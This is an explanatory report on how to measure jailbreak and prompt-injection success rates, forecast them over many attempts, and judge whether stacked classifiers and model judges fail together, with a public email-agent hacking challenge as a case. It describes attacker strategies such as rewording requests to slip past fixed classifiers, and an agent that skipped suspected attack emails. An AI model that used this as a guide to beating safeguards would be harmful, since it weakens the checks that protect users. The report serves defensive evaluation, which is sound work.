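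The method also overestimates p for some requests, because a single lucky success in 100 attempts gives a p of 1%. But the two errors don't cancel. Any request with at least one success in 100 gets a predicted chance of breach of at least 99.99% at 1,000 attempts, while all the others get zero. The plug-in forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore practically the same as the share of requests already breached in the first 100, so it leaves out nearly all the growth it is supposed to predict.

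In the Beta method, zero successes in 100 is only evidence that p is probably small. Feng and colleagues find the α and β that make the whole set of observed success counts most likely. Then, to forecast the rate at N attempts from n attempts per request, they start from the measured ASR@n and use the law only for the growth beyond it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

For random perturbation against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted α was 0.37 with one of the graders. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts should cut the unbreached share to 10^(−0.37), or 43%, of its earlier value. About 23% of requests were unbreached at 100 attempts, so roughly 10% should remain at 1,000, compared with a measured share of 7%.

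The results with this grader, a model trained to judge HarmBench answers, were as follows:

| Attack type | Model | Measured at 1,000 attempts | Plug-in forecast | Beta forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random perturbation | GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random perturbation | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Learned additions | GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Learned additions | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
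| Rewriting | GPT-4.1-mini | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Rewriting | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

Across the 12 combinations, the mean error was 1.66 percentage points for the Beta method and 12.04 for the plug-in method. Several combinations were easy to predict because the attack's success rate was already close to 100% by 100 attempts. The Beta method's advantage was largest where the success rate still had far to rise. Its largest error was 6 points, and it underestimated the success rate in 9 of the 12 cases, so a defender should probably treat its forecasts as slightly optimistic.

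This is good evidence that the method works for a tenfold extrapolation, but weaker evidence for larger ones. In a statistical check, 9 of the 12 sets of results were consistent with a Beta distribution. But the check mostly reflects goals that succeed fairly often, and the forecast at very large N depends on goals that almost never succeed. Armour testers have the same difficulty when they use a curve fitted to shots near V50 to estimate penetration at much lower speeds.

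The fitted α and β also depend on the requests, attack, model and grader used. Using 40 requests instead of 159 raised the mean error from 1.7 to 2.9 points. In a simulation with α = 0.4, β = 4 and a total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues got the steadiest estimate of α from about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Testers may therefore learn more by adding requests than by making hundreds of extra attempts at the ones they have.

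### Rankings that reverse

Against GPT-4.1-mini, learned additions succeeded more often than random perturbation with one attempt per request. By 15 attempts, random perturbation was ahead, and by 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for learned additions.

The fitted distributions explain why. The average p was about 27% for learned additions and 15% for random perturbation. For learned additions, α was only 0.16, compared with 0.37 for random perturbation, and β was also below 1, so p was close to zero or 100% for many requests. Learned additions therefore tended to work quickly or hardly at all, like an attack on filter B. Random perturbation was less likely to work on any given attempt, but it had some chance on more of the requests.

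If the fitted law held far beyond 1,000 attempts, random perturbation would succeed on 95% of requests after about 2,900 attempts each, and learned additions after more than 20 million. The second figure shouldn't be taken literally, since some requests may be immune to learned additions. Under a Beta distribution, no request has a p of exactly zero, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% eventually. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction π of requests is unbreakable and the success rate levels off at 1 − π. Over 1,000 attempts, a curve that is levelling off can look much like one that is climbing very slowly.

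The ranking of two models can also reverse as attempts increase. Under random perturbation, the fits with the HarmBench grader imply a single-attempt success rate of about 5% against Llama-3.1-8B and 15% against GPT-4.1-mini, so Llama looks three times as safe. At 1,000 attempts, however, the attack had succeeded on 98% of requests on Llama and 93% on GPT-4.1-mini. With the other grader, the two models had nearly equal rates at 1,000 attempts. With either grader, a single-attempt test would have misled someone choosing between the models about their resistance to a persistent attacker.

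### Whether growth stays slow

The Beta law implies that the last few goals take a very long time to reach. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, show when this holds and when it doesn't. If some goals are almost perfectly safe, with a p as close to zero as one likes, the unbreached share shrinks as a power of N, as in the Beta model. If even the safest goal has a p above some minimum, the share eventually shrinks exponentially. Their general formula is

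1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN),

where C and ν are constants and e^(−μ) is the chance that an attempt fails on the safest goals. If that chance is practically 100%, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If the safest goals have a p of 1%, on the other hand, fewer than 1 in 20,000 goals should remain after 1,000 attempts.

In experiments on open models, Halder and colleagues found that the chance of a breach grew slowly, at a polynomial rate, when they sent harmful requests unaltered. It grew faster, consistent with the exponential form, when they added strong attack text. A more capable commercial model still showed polynomial growth under attack. They conclude that the form of growth depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. A forecast fitted to a weak attack could therefore badly underestimate the chance of a breach under a stronger one, because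 the stronger attack may increase p on every goal and leave none with p close to zero.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both the power law and the explanation of the exponential growth. He made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests on two small open models. A true power law would have a fixed exponent at large N, but the exponent he measured rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of settling. In his model, the logarithm of p roughly follows a normal distribution across goals. This distribution has fewer extremely hard goals than a Beta distribution, so the unbreached share shrinks faster and faster.

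Biroli fitted his curve to results at up to 100 attempts and used it to predict results at up to 10,000. Its estimates of the unbreached share were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, while Feng and colleagues' Beta law was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other. On the smaller model, the two curves diverged only when fewer than 1 in 1,000 goals remained unbreached, where a factor of two hardly changes the overall success rate. That error would matter more to a defender who must keep attackers from ever reaching a few particular goals. The automated grader used for these figures was poor. People who checked a sample of its positive results from the smaller model judged only 14% of them harmful. But Biroli's curve also predicted better than the Beta law when he repeated the comparison with stricter grading.

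Biroli attributes the switch to exponential growth to the limited number of requests in a test. In a test with 400 requests, once the attacker has breached nearly all but the hardest, the unbreached share after N attempts is approximately (1 − p_min)^N / 400, where p_min is the chance per attempt of breaching the hardest request. This share shrinks exponentially. In Biroli's data, the switch came later when he included more requests, which supports his explanation. It doesn't fully account for what Halder and colleagues found, because they saw different growth with and without attack text on the same requests. Still, the far end of any curve measured on a few hundred requests may describe only the hardest one or two.

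### Repeating a request and rewording it

All of these methods assume that attempts at a given goal are independent. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who use earlier results to choose the next attempt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, notes that near-duplicate, independent and adaptive attempts produce different curves, so a success rate at 100 attempts means little unless the tester says how the attempts were made.

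Feng and colleagues tested models without classifiers around them. In a stack, p can vary between wordings of the same request as well as between goals. Suppose that an input classifier always blocks 90% of wordings and always passes the rest, and that the model answers 10% of the requests that reach it. The average chance of success per attempt is 1%. An attacker who tries 100 different wordings, chosen independently, has a 63% chance of success. An attacker who picks one wording and sends it 100 times has only about a 10% chance, because there is a 90% chance that the classifier always blocks that wording.

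Biroli gives a formula that separates the two kinds of repetition. If the attacker makes N variations of a request and sends each one M times, then

ASR@(N, M) = 1 − average over goals of [average over variations of (1 − p)^M]^N,

where p is now the chance of success for a particular variation of a particular request. For the same total number of attempts, sending new variations is always at least as effective as resending old ones. In his tests, which had no input classifier, the two were about equally effective as long as M was small. A classifier that gives the same text the same score every time would make the difference much larger. A tester who resends one fixed wording could then greatly overestimate how well the stack resists an attacker who rewords his requests.

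## Estimating rare failures from a limited number of trials

When every attempt in a test fails, the observed success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising such a clean result becomes. Testers usually draw the line at the p that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives this upper 95% limit:

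p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n unless n is small. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for n above 30, as a reminder that an operation with no complications so far may still carry a risk.

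| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 6,000 | 0.0499% | 0.05% |

A rifle plate design that stops all 36 shots in the RF3 test could still let through as many as 8% of such shots.

If p were above the limit, a test of that size would produce at least one breach more than 95% of the time. A tester who wants more certainty can replace 0.05 with a smaller number, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for early medical trials. With 0.01, the limit is about 4.6/n.

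### The email-agent challenge

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent called Fiu an email address and invited the public to make it leak a file of secrets. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, with about 15 lines of instructions against revealing the file or obeying emails. Irarrázaval (2026) reports in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that after three days, 1,600 senders had sent 4,000 emails and the secret had not leaked. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that the total later reached about 6,000 attempts by 2,000 people, still without a leak.

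If the 6,000 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, p could still be 0.05%. At that rate, the chance of at least one breach in another 10,000 attempts would be 99%. Willison thinks the result suggests that AI companies' training against such attacks is working. He still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where those 6,000 attempts failed.

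The 99% is a worst case, since it uses the highest p that the limit allows. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using such limits in further predictions can mislead. It recommends a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a stated belief about p and updates it with the data. If every p from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the challenge, the chance of a breach in another 10,000 attempts would be 62%. Another common starting point, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives 39%. The two answers differ this much because a test with no breaches gives little information about how small p is.

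*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several limits exaggerates the risk further. Suppose that 100 attempts at each of three goals all fail. The limit for each goal is 2.95%, and combining the three limits gives an attacker who tries each goal once up to an 8.6% chance of a breach. But if p were 2.95% for every goal, all 300 attempts would fail in only about one in 8,000 tests. Treating the data instead as 100 rounds, each with one attempt at every goal, gives a limit of 2.95% for the whole round.

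### Why a crowd's attempts are neither independent nor alike

One person sent Fiu 20 variations of an email in four minutes, and these probably tended to fail for the same reasons. If each person's emails always succeeded or failed together, the challenge would amount to 2,000 independent attempts, and the limit would be 0.15%.

Earlier emails also affected how Fiu handled later ones. After a few hundred attacks, it began to skip emails that looked like further attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it recorded in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An agent with an ordinary inbox would have had much less reason to be suspicious. A skipped email still counts as a failed attack, but it shows little about whether the model would have resisted that email after processing it properly.

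The senders also differed in skill. If attempts are independent but have different chances of success, the 0.05% limit still holds for their average. But if only six of the 6,000 emails came from experts, their six failures would rule out only success rates above 39%. An expert's email could have a one-in-three chance of working, and all six would quite possibly still have failed.

Participants also could not learn much from failure. According to the challenge's website, hackmyclaw (2026), Fiu read its email every three hours and did not reply to failed attempts. Anyone who sent automated mass emails could be limited or banned. Irarrázaval says that most attacks were one-off attempts, and that someone who patiently exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once. Most of these conditions probably made Fiu look safer than it would be against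 a determined attacker.

### Intervals for small counts

If a test produces a few breaches, the *Clopper–Pearson interval* gives a range for p. For c breaches in n independent attempts, its upper end is the p at which c or fewer breaches would have a 2.5% chance. Its lower end is the p at which c or more would have a 2.5% chance. For 1,000 attempts, the intervals are:

| Breaches | Observed rate | 95% interval |
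|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.06% to 0.87% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.48% to 1.83% |

Statisticians call the interval exact because it is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. The shortcut of adding and subtracting about two standard errors works badly for small counts. For one breach in 1,000, it gives a range from −0.1% to 0.3%, which includes impossible negative values and has an upper limit well below the exact one.

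The interval's upper end for zero breaches is 0.37% here, compared with 0.3% under the rule of three, because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule allows 5% at one end. Either is acceptable if testers say which one they used.

### Many tries at a few goals

A tester with a budget of 1,000 attempts could make 100 at each of 10 goals or one at each of 1,000 goals. Suppose that a filter always fails on 10% of goals and never fails on the rest. A random choice of 10 goals has a 35% chance of including none of the weak ones. The tester would see all 1,000 attempts blocked and might conclude from the rule of three that the miss rate is below 0.3%, when it is 10%. One attempt at each of 1,000 goals would produce about 100 breaches.

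With the first design, the tester's only evidence about other goals is that 10 out of 10 held. The exact limit for 10 trials is 26%, so up to about a quarter of all goals could be weak. For each of the 10 tested goals, 100 failed attempts put its p below about 3%, which may be what a defender wants to know if he cares about a few particular goals.

In less extreme cases, statisticians estimate how many independent attempts the data are worth. If a test makes m attempts at each goal, and the results of two attempts at the same goal have a correlation of ρ, then n attempts in total carry about as much information on the average miss rate as

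n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this correlation by repeating the same automated attack on an undefended model with different random choices. The results for the same goal had an average correlation of 0.62. With that ρ, 1,000 attempts divided among 10 goals are worth about 16 independent attempts. In a statistical model fitted to all their defences, the choice of goal accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded.

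Their full stack stopped all 300 attacks on the more resistant of their two models. They report finding no successful attack within their search budget and do not claim a success rate of zero. The attacks were three runs at each of 100 goals, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate of 1% if the runs were independent, but 3% if all three runs at a goal always had the same result.

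### Success within k tries

Suppose that a tester has recorded n tries at a goal, c of them successful, and wants the chance of at least one success within k tries. The tester could look only at the first k tries, but this would waste the others. A better method is to consider every possible set of k tries from the n and work out what share of the sets contain a success. This gives

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

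where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

With 20 tries, 2 successes and k = 5, there are 15,504 possible sets of five tries, and 8,568 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 0.447. The plug-in formula treats the observed rate of 10% as the true p and gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.410.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) credits the estimator to Chen and colleagues' 2021 work on models that write code, and proves that the estimator is unbiased, or right on average over many repetitions of the test. The plug-in formula is too low on average because the success curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the answer by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

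For a single goal, this bias is small compared with the uncertainty from only 20 tries. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 2 successes in 20 tries is 1.2% to 32%, so the chance of success within five tries could be from 6% to 85%. Averaging over hundreds of goals reduces the random error but not the bias, so the choice of formula matters more in a large test.

The estimator works only up to k = n, because you can't draw 30 different tries from a record of 20. No other formula is unbiased for k > n, because the expected value of any estimate based on n tries is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while the true chance, 1 − (1 − p)^k, has degree k.

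At k = n, the estimate for each goal is noisy because it is 1 if any try succeeded and 0 if none did. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends recording two to four times as many tries as k. For a set of 974 programming problems, it gives a worst-case margin of error of 1.4 or 2.0 percentage points, depending on the setting. With only 100 problems, the same calculation would give about 4 or 6 points. These margins cover chance variation in the tries on those particular problems, but not in which problems the tester chose.

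The estimator also assumes that the order of the tries doesn't matter. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same assumption when it calculates how much the estimate varies for a task with a given p. If an attacker improved over 20 tries and succeeded only on the last two, the formula would still give a probability of 0.447 for at least one success in five tries, even though the first five all failed.

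### Grader errors add up

A grader that wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses as breaches can greatly inflate the measured breach rate when a test makes many attempts at each goal. If the test makes 200 attempts per goal and counts a goal as breached when any response is flagged, about 63% of goals will be counted as breached even if the model never gives an unsafe answer. This figure is 1 − 0.995^200, which assumes that the grader's errors are independent.

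More generally, if the grader misses a share m of real breaches and wrongly flags a share f of safe responses, it will flag each attempt with probability

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

The table shows how the two kinds of error affect a test of 200 attempts per goal, if every goal has the same p.

| True p per attempt | Goals really breached | Reported if f = 0.5% and m = 0 | Reported if f = 0 and m = 30% |
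|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 70% | 13% |
| 1% | 87% | 95% | 75% |

False alarms distort the results most when real breaches are rare. A missed breach matters less, because the grader may catch another one on the same goal. To keep the share of goals with a false report below 5% after 200 attempts per goal, the false-alarm rate per safe response, f, would have to be below about 0.026%. By the rule of three, confirming that would take about 11,700 safe responses with no false alarms. It is usually easier to have a person check every response the grader flags.

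*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much the choice of grader can change the measured success rate over repeated attempts. When unchanged harmful requests were sent many times, a crude check that looked only for refusal phrases reported success on 100% of goals. A stricter grader, which used a language model, gave 50%, close to the roughly 42% that the paper estimates from manual review.

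*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected the success rates of several attacks by multiplying them by the grader's precision, the share of flagged responses that were really harmful. In one comparison, an attack based on repeated sampling fell from the highest success rate to the lowest after this correction. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) instead estimated the chance that at least one of the flagged responses for a goal was really harmful. Its correction lowered success rates significantly in some settings, but repeated sampling remained highly effective because most successful runs had produced several harmful responses.

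The second correction seems better when a goal has several flagged responses. If the grader's precision is 70%, a single flagged response has a 70% chance of being genuine. With three flagged responses, the chance that at least one is genuine rises to 97% if the grader's errors are independent. If the grader makes the same mistake on all three, the extra responses add no information, and multiplying by 70% is correct.

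### How consistent one grader was

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their grader, a language model set to temperature zero, twice on the same input in 6,474 cases. Its score differed between the two runs in 17.6% of cases, and its verdict on whether a breach had occurred differed in 4.7%. They therefore had it judge each response five times and took the majority verdict, which reduces random errors but not consistent ones.

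The grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, apparently because of their content. Most of these came from the more successful attack, and a second grader classified 167 of the 240 as breaches. Counting all 240 as safe would have lowered that attack's measured success rate against most of the defences by 7 to 9 percentage points.

One of the researchers then labelled 618 responses without seeing the graders' verdicts. The researcher found 494 breaches and the graders found 402, with 342 in common, so the graders had missed 152 breaches and raised 60 false alarms. Most of the 618 were responses on which the main grader had returned contradictory verdicts or none, so its error rate on ordinary responses was presumably much lower. The check also relied on one person's judgement, though when that person relabelled a sample, 93% of the labels were the same.

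The graders therefore understated the success rate in this test, which counted one final response per run. If a test instead counted a goal as breached when the graders flagged any one of hundreds of responses, they could overstate the success rate even with a much lower false-alarm rate.

A result of no reported breaches is also weaker evidence if graders miss some breaches. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. The guide also recommends the rule of three, which applies only to harms that the study would have detected. If graders catch 69% of breaches, as they did in the sample of 618, then 1,000 attempts without a reported breach put the limit for p at about 0.43% instead of 0.3%.

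### Beyond the tested budget

Estimating the attack success rate for more attempts than were tested requires an assumption about the goals for which the defence has not yet failed. The Beta model makes this assumption through the shape of its distribution, and its forecast fails if attackers learn or the company updates its filter. The forecast would also be wrong if the grader reported false breaches at a constant rate, because the model would treat them as real and predict more of them.

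The mean error of Feng and colleagues' forecasts for 1,000 attempts fell from 2.3 percentage points with 50 attempts per request to 1.3 with 200. They also used 200 attempts per request to predict how many an attacker would need to breach 95% of requests. In three cases they predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These predictions are good, but none is far beyond the 200 attempts already made.

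Feng and colleagues give a confidence interval for such forecasts, based on the uncertainty in α, the parameter that sets how fast the unbreached share shrinks. Suppose that 23% of goals remain unbreached after 100 attempts and α is between 0.27 and 0.47. The forecast is then that 8% to 12% will remain after 1,000 attempts and 0.9% to 3.6% after 100,000, where the upper bound is four times the lower. These ranges assume that the Beta distribution has the right shape, so the real uncertainty is greater.

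Showing directly that p is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent attempts without a breach. If one breach occurs, the total needed rises to about 474,000. A filter that only just meets the target will usually fail this test. A filter with a true p of one in 200,000 has a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 attempts without a breach. For a 90% chance, its p would have to be about one in 2.8 million.

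The email-agent challenge cost about $500 for 6,000 attempts, so 300,000 would cost about $25,000 at the same price. A large AI company could afford that, but a grader with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would also flag about 1,500 safe responses for someone to check. The attempts would also need to cover many different goals. If a filter always failed on 2% of goals, a random choice of 100 goals would include none of them 13% of the time. The tester could then make 3,000 attempts at each goal without a breach and report a miss rate below one in 100,000, when the true rate was one in 50.

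## Whether the failure rates of stacked layers multiply

Suppose that two layers each miss 10% of harmful attempts. If the second layer does as well on the attempts that get past the first as it does on attempts in general, it catches 90% of them, and the pair misses only 1%. This is the product rule. For layers that fail independently, the stack's miss rate is

p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k,

where p₁ is the miss rate of the first layer, p₂ that of the second, and so on. Three layers that each miss 10% would together miss 0.1%, and six would miss one attempt in a million.

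But the attempts that reach the second layer are not a random sample, because whatever got them past the first may get them past the second too. A poisoner who poses as a chemistry student, for example, might get past both an input classifier and an output classifier with the same story.

### Correlation between two layers

To measure the overlap, a tester runs the same attempts past both layers and writes down a 1 for each miss and a 0 for each catch. The correlation between the two columns of figures is called φ (phi). It is 0 if the layers fail independently, 1 if they always miss the same attempts, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The exact joint miss rate, as Alotaibi and Ahmed set out, is

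p₁p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the product rule, and the second corrects for correlation. If two layers each have a 10% miss rate and φ is 0.4, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 4.6%.

| Miss rate of each layer | Joint miss rate if φ = 0 | If φ = 0.1 | If φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.41% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.010% | 0.040% |

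Correlation matters more as the layers get better. Cutting each layer's miss rate tenfold would cut the joint miss rate a hundredfold if the layers failed independently, but with a φ of 0.4 the joint rate falls only about tenfold. For two layers that each miss one attempt in a thousand, a φ of just 0.1 makes the joint miss rate about 100 times what the product rule predicts.

A low φ can also be misleading, because φ can reach 1 only if the two layers have the same miss rate. If one layer misses 1% of attempts and the other misses 50%, φ can't exceed about 0.1. At that value, the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so adding it blocks no more attempts.

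### Attempts that are hard for every layer to catch

Layers can fail together simply because some cases are harder than others, even if their designers share no data, methods or ideas. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for computer programs that several teams write separately to do the same job.

Suppose that 10% of harmful attempts are well disguised. Each layer has a 55% chance of missing a disguised attempt and a 5% chance of missing any other, which averages out at 10%. On any particular attempt, the two layers fail independently. Their joint miss rate is nevertheless

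0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25%,

more than three times the 1% that the product rule predicts, and φ is 0.25. Disguised attempts make up 93% of the joint misses. A third layer of the same kind would reduce the miss rate to 1.7%, when the product rule predicts 0.1%.

If θ is the chance that a layer misses a given attempt, two such layers have a joint miss rate equal to the average of θ², which is the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. The variance is zero only if every attempt is equally hard to catch. For two unlike layers, Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, replaces the variance with the covariance of their chances of missing an attempt. This covariance is positive if the same attempts tend to be hard for both layers.

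Variation between attacks makes each added layer less useful to the defender, because the attacks that get past the earlier layers are increasingly hard to catch. This is the opposite of the effect that variation between goals had on repeated attempts, where the attacker's progress slowed because the remaining goals were increasingly hard to reach.

The covariance can also be negative. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions developed by different methods, and showed that using different methods makes joint failure less likely. If what is hard for one method is easy for the other, the two versions can fail together less often than the product rule predicts, but it is difficult in practice to find two such methods.

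### Programs written independently

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Engineers had proposed running several versions of a critical program side by side and taking a majority vote, on the theory that the versions would rarely make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a version only after it passed 200 random tests.

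This gave them 27 programs, which they ran on a million random tests and compared with a reference program that had already passed several million. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on some tests as many as eight failed at once. Even if each program had failed on 1% of the tests, which is more often than any of them did, the chance of eight failing together on any of the million tests would have been only about 1 in 5,000 if their failures were independent.

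In a passage quoted on the engineer Jack Ganssle's blog, Knight and Leveson reject independence at the 99% confidence level, but only for the problem they set. Some supporters of the voting method disputed the work, and the two published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accused critics of misdescribing it. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation rather well.

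The same thing happens when AI systems write the programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to coding agents from several companies, in three programming languages. They accepted 48 of the programs and ran a million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

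Majority voting still reduced failures despite the correlation between programs, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average for a group would have been less than one. Results also varied widely between groups. 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, while the others averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than a single program. Whether redundancy worked therefore depended heavily on which three programs were voting.

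Testing cannot confirm independence when failures are extremely rare, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two layers each miss one attempt in 10,000, the product rule predicts one joint miss in 100 million. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 million attempts without a joint miss to show that the rate is that low. About 300,000 such attempts would rule out a correlation (φ) of 0.1, but not one of 0.001, which would still make joint misses 11 times as frequent as the product rule predicts.

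### Common causes and the beta factor

Designers of redundant safety equipment often account for correlated failures with a single number, the *beta factor* (β). It is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables the other components, such as a power cut that stops two redundant pumps. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

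If two components each fail with probability p, and their other failures are independent, the chance that both fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 1% and β = 10%, this is about 0.11%, or 11 times the product. When two components are equally reliable and failures are rare, β is nearly the same as φ.

The two models of correlation differ for stacks of more than two layers. In the beta model, a third layer hardly helps, because a common cause disables it along with the others. In the example with disguised attempts, a third layer roughly halved the miss rate. Results for pairs of layers alone cannot show which model fits a larger stack.

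The beta factor also shows that a little correlation can greatly raise the failure rate of a long stack. Dung and Mai's example has ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten techniques fail together is one in ten billion. If 10% of each technique's failures had a cause common to all ten, that chance would be 1%.

### A rule filter and four language-model judges

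Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint misses for stacks that allow or block an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database. The test used 1,119 actions, 560 of them labelled as ones the stack should block. No attacker adapted the actions to get past the layers.

One layer was a set of 174 rules that search the text of the action for particular patterns. The other four were general-purpose language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions, and the rules missed 13.4%.

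| | Haiku and Opus | Rules and Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Joint miss rate by the product rule | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Measured joint miss rate | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| 95% interval for the joint rate | 3.5% to 7.4% | 0.5% to 2.6% |
| φ | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| Equivalent number of layers | 1.32 | 2.06 |

The two judges together missed nearly five times as many harmful actions as the product of their separate miss rates predicts. Haiku let through 10.5% of all the harmful actions but 49% of those that Opus had missed. The combined miss rate of the rules and Opus was very close to the product of their separate rates.

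Yang's *equivalent number of layers* is the number of independent layers that would give the measured joint miss rate. If P is that rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, then

n = ln P / ln g.

For the two judges, g is 0.105 and P is 0.052, so n = −2.96 / −2.25, or 1.32. Adding the second judge was worth about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and Opus, g is the square root of 0.134 × 0.105, or 0.119, and P is 0.0125. This gives n = −4.38 / −2.13, or 2.06, which is close to the value of 2 at which the product rule holds exactly. If the layers overlap completely, n is 1 when their miss rates are equal and somewhat more when they differ, so Yang reports this minimum alongside each result. For the rules and Opus, it is 1.06.

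Other pairs showed the same pattern. Any two judges together were worth 1.21 to 1.57 layers, while the rules combined with any one judge were worth 1.80 to 2.13. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. Yang later added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its pairings with the other judges were worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers.

These ranges count an action as caught if a layer sent it to a human for review, although the test included no human reviewer. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to review, far more than any other layer. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if review counts as a catch, but 9.8% if it does not. Counting review as a miss reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time to GPT-5.5's disadvantage. The main result still held, with the judge pairs worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers and the rule pairs 1.86 to 2.09.

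The near-perfect result for the rules is uncertain because it rests on seven joint misses, and the interval in the table includes rates nearly twice the product. Yang planned a formal test of whether the rules and the judges were close to independent, but none of the four pairs passed it, mostly because 560 actions were too few. The study therefore found no correlation between rules and judges but didn't rule one out.

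The choice of actions also favoured the rules. The project that built them had tuned them on one of the three collections of actions and patched them after seeing another, and they missed only about 6% of harmful actions in each. They missed 53% in the third collection, which mostly concerned cloud computing and other areas the rules did not cover. When Yang ran the rules and the three Claude judges on risky commands collected by another team, every layer missed most of the commands. On these commands, the overlap between the rules' misses and a judge's was only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, though two judges' misses still overlapped more.

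### Why a layer's own accuracy did not predict its contribution

Yang also measured the effect of adding a layer to a stack of three judges. Four judges make four possible stacks of three, and the table totals the extra harmful actions caught across them, so the same action can count more than once. It uses the stricter count, in which sending an action for review is a miss.

| Layer added to three judges | Its own miss rate | Extra harmful actions caught |
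|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with an extra set for cloud computing | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the average judge were about equally accurate on their own, but the rules caught four times as many of the harmful actions that the other judges had missed. The four stacks let through 98 harmful actions in total. The rules caught 88% of these, and 86% of harmful actions overall. A fourth judge caught only 22% of the 98, although it caught 87% of harmful actions overall.

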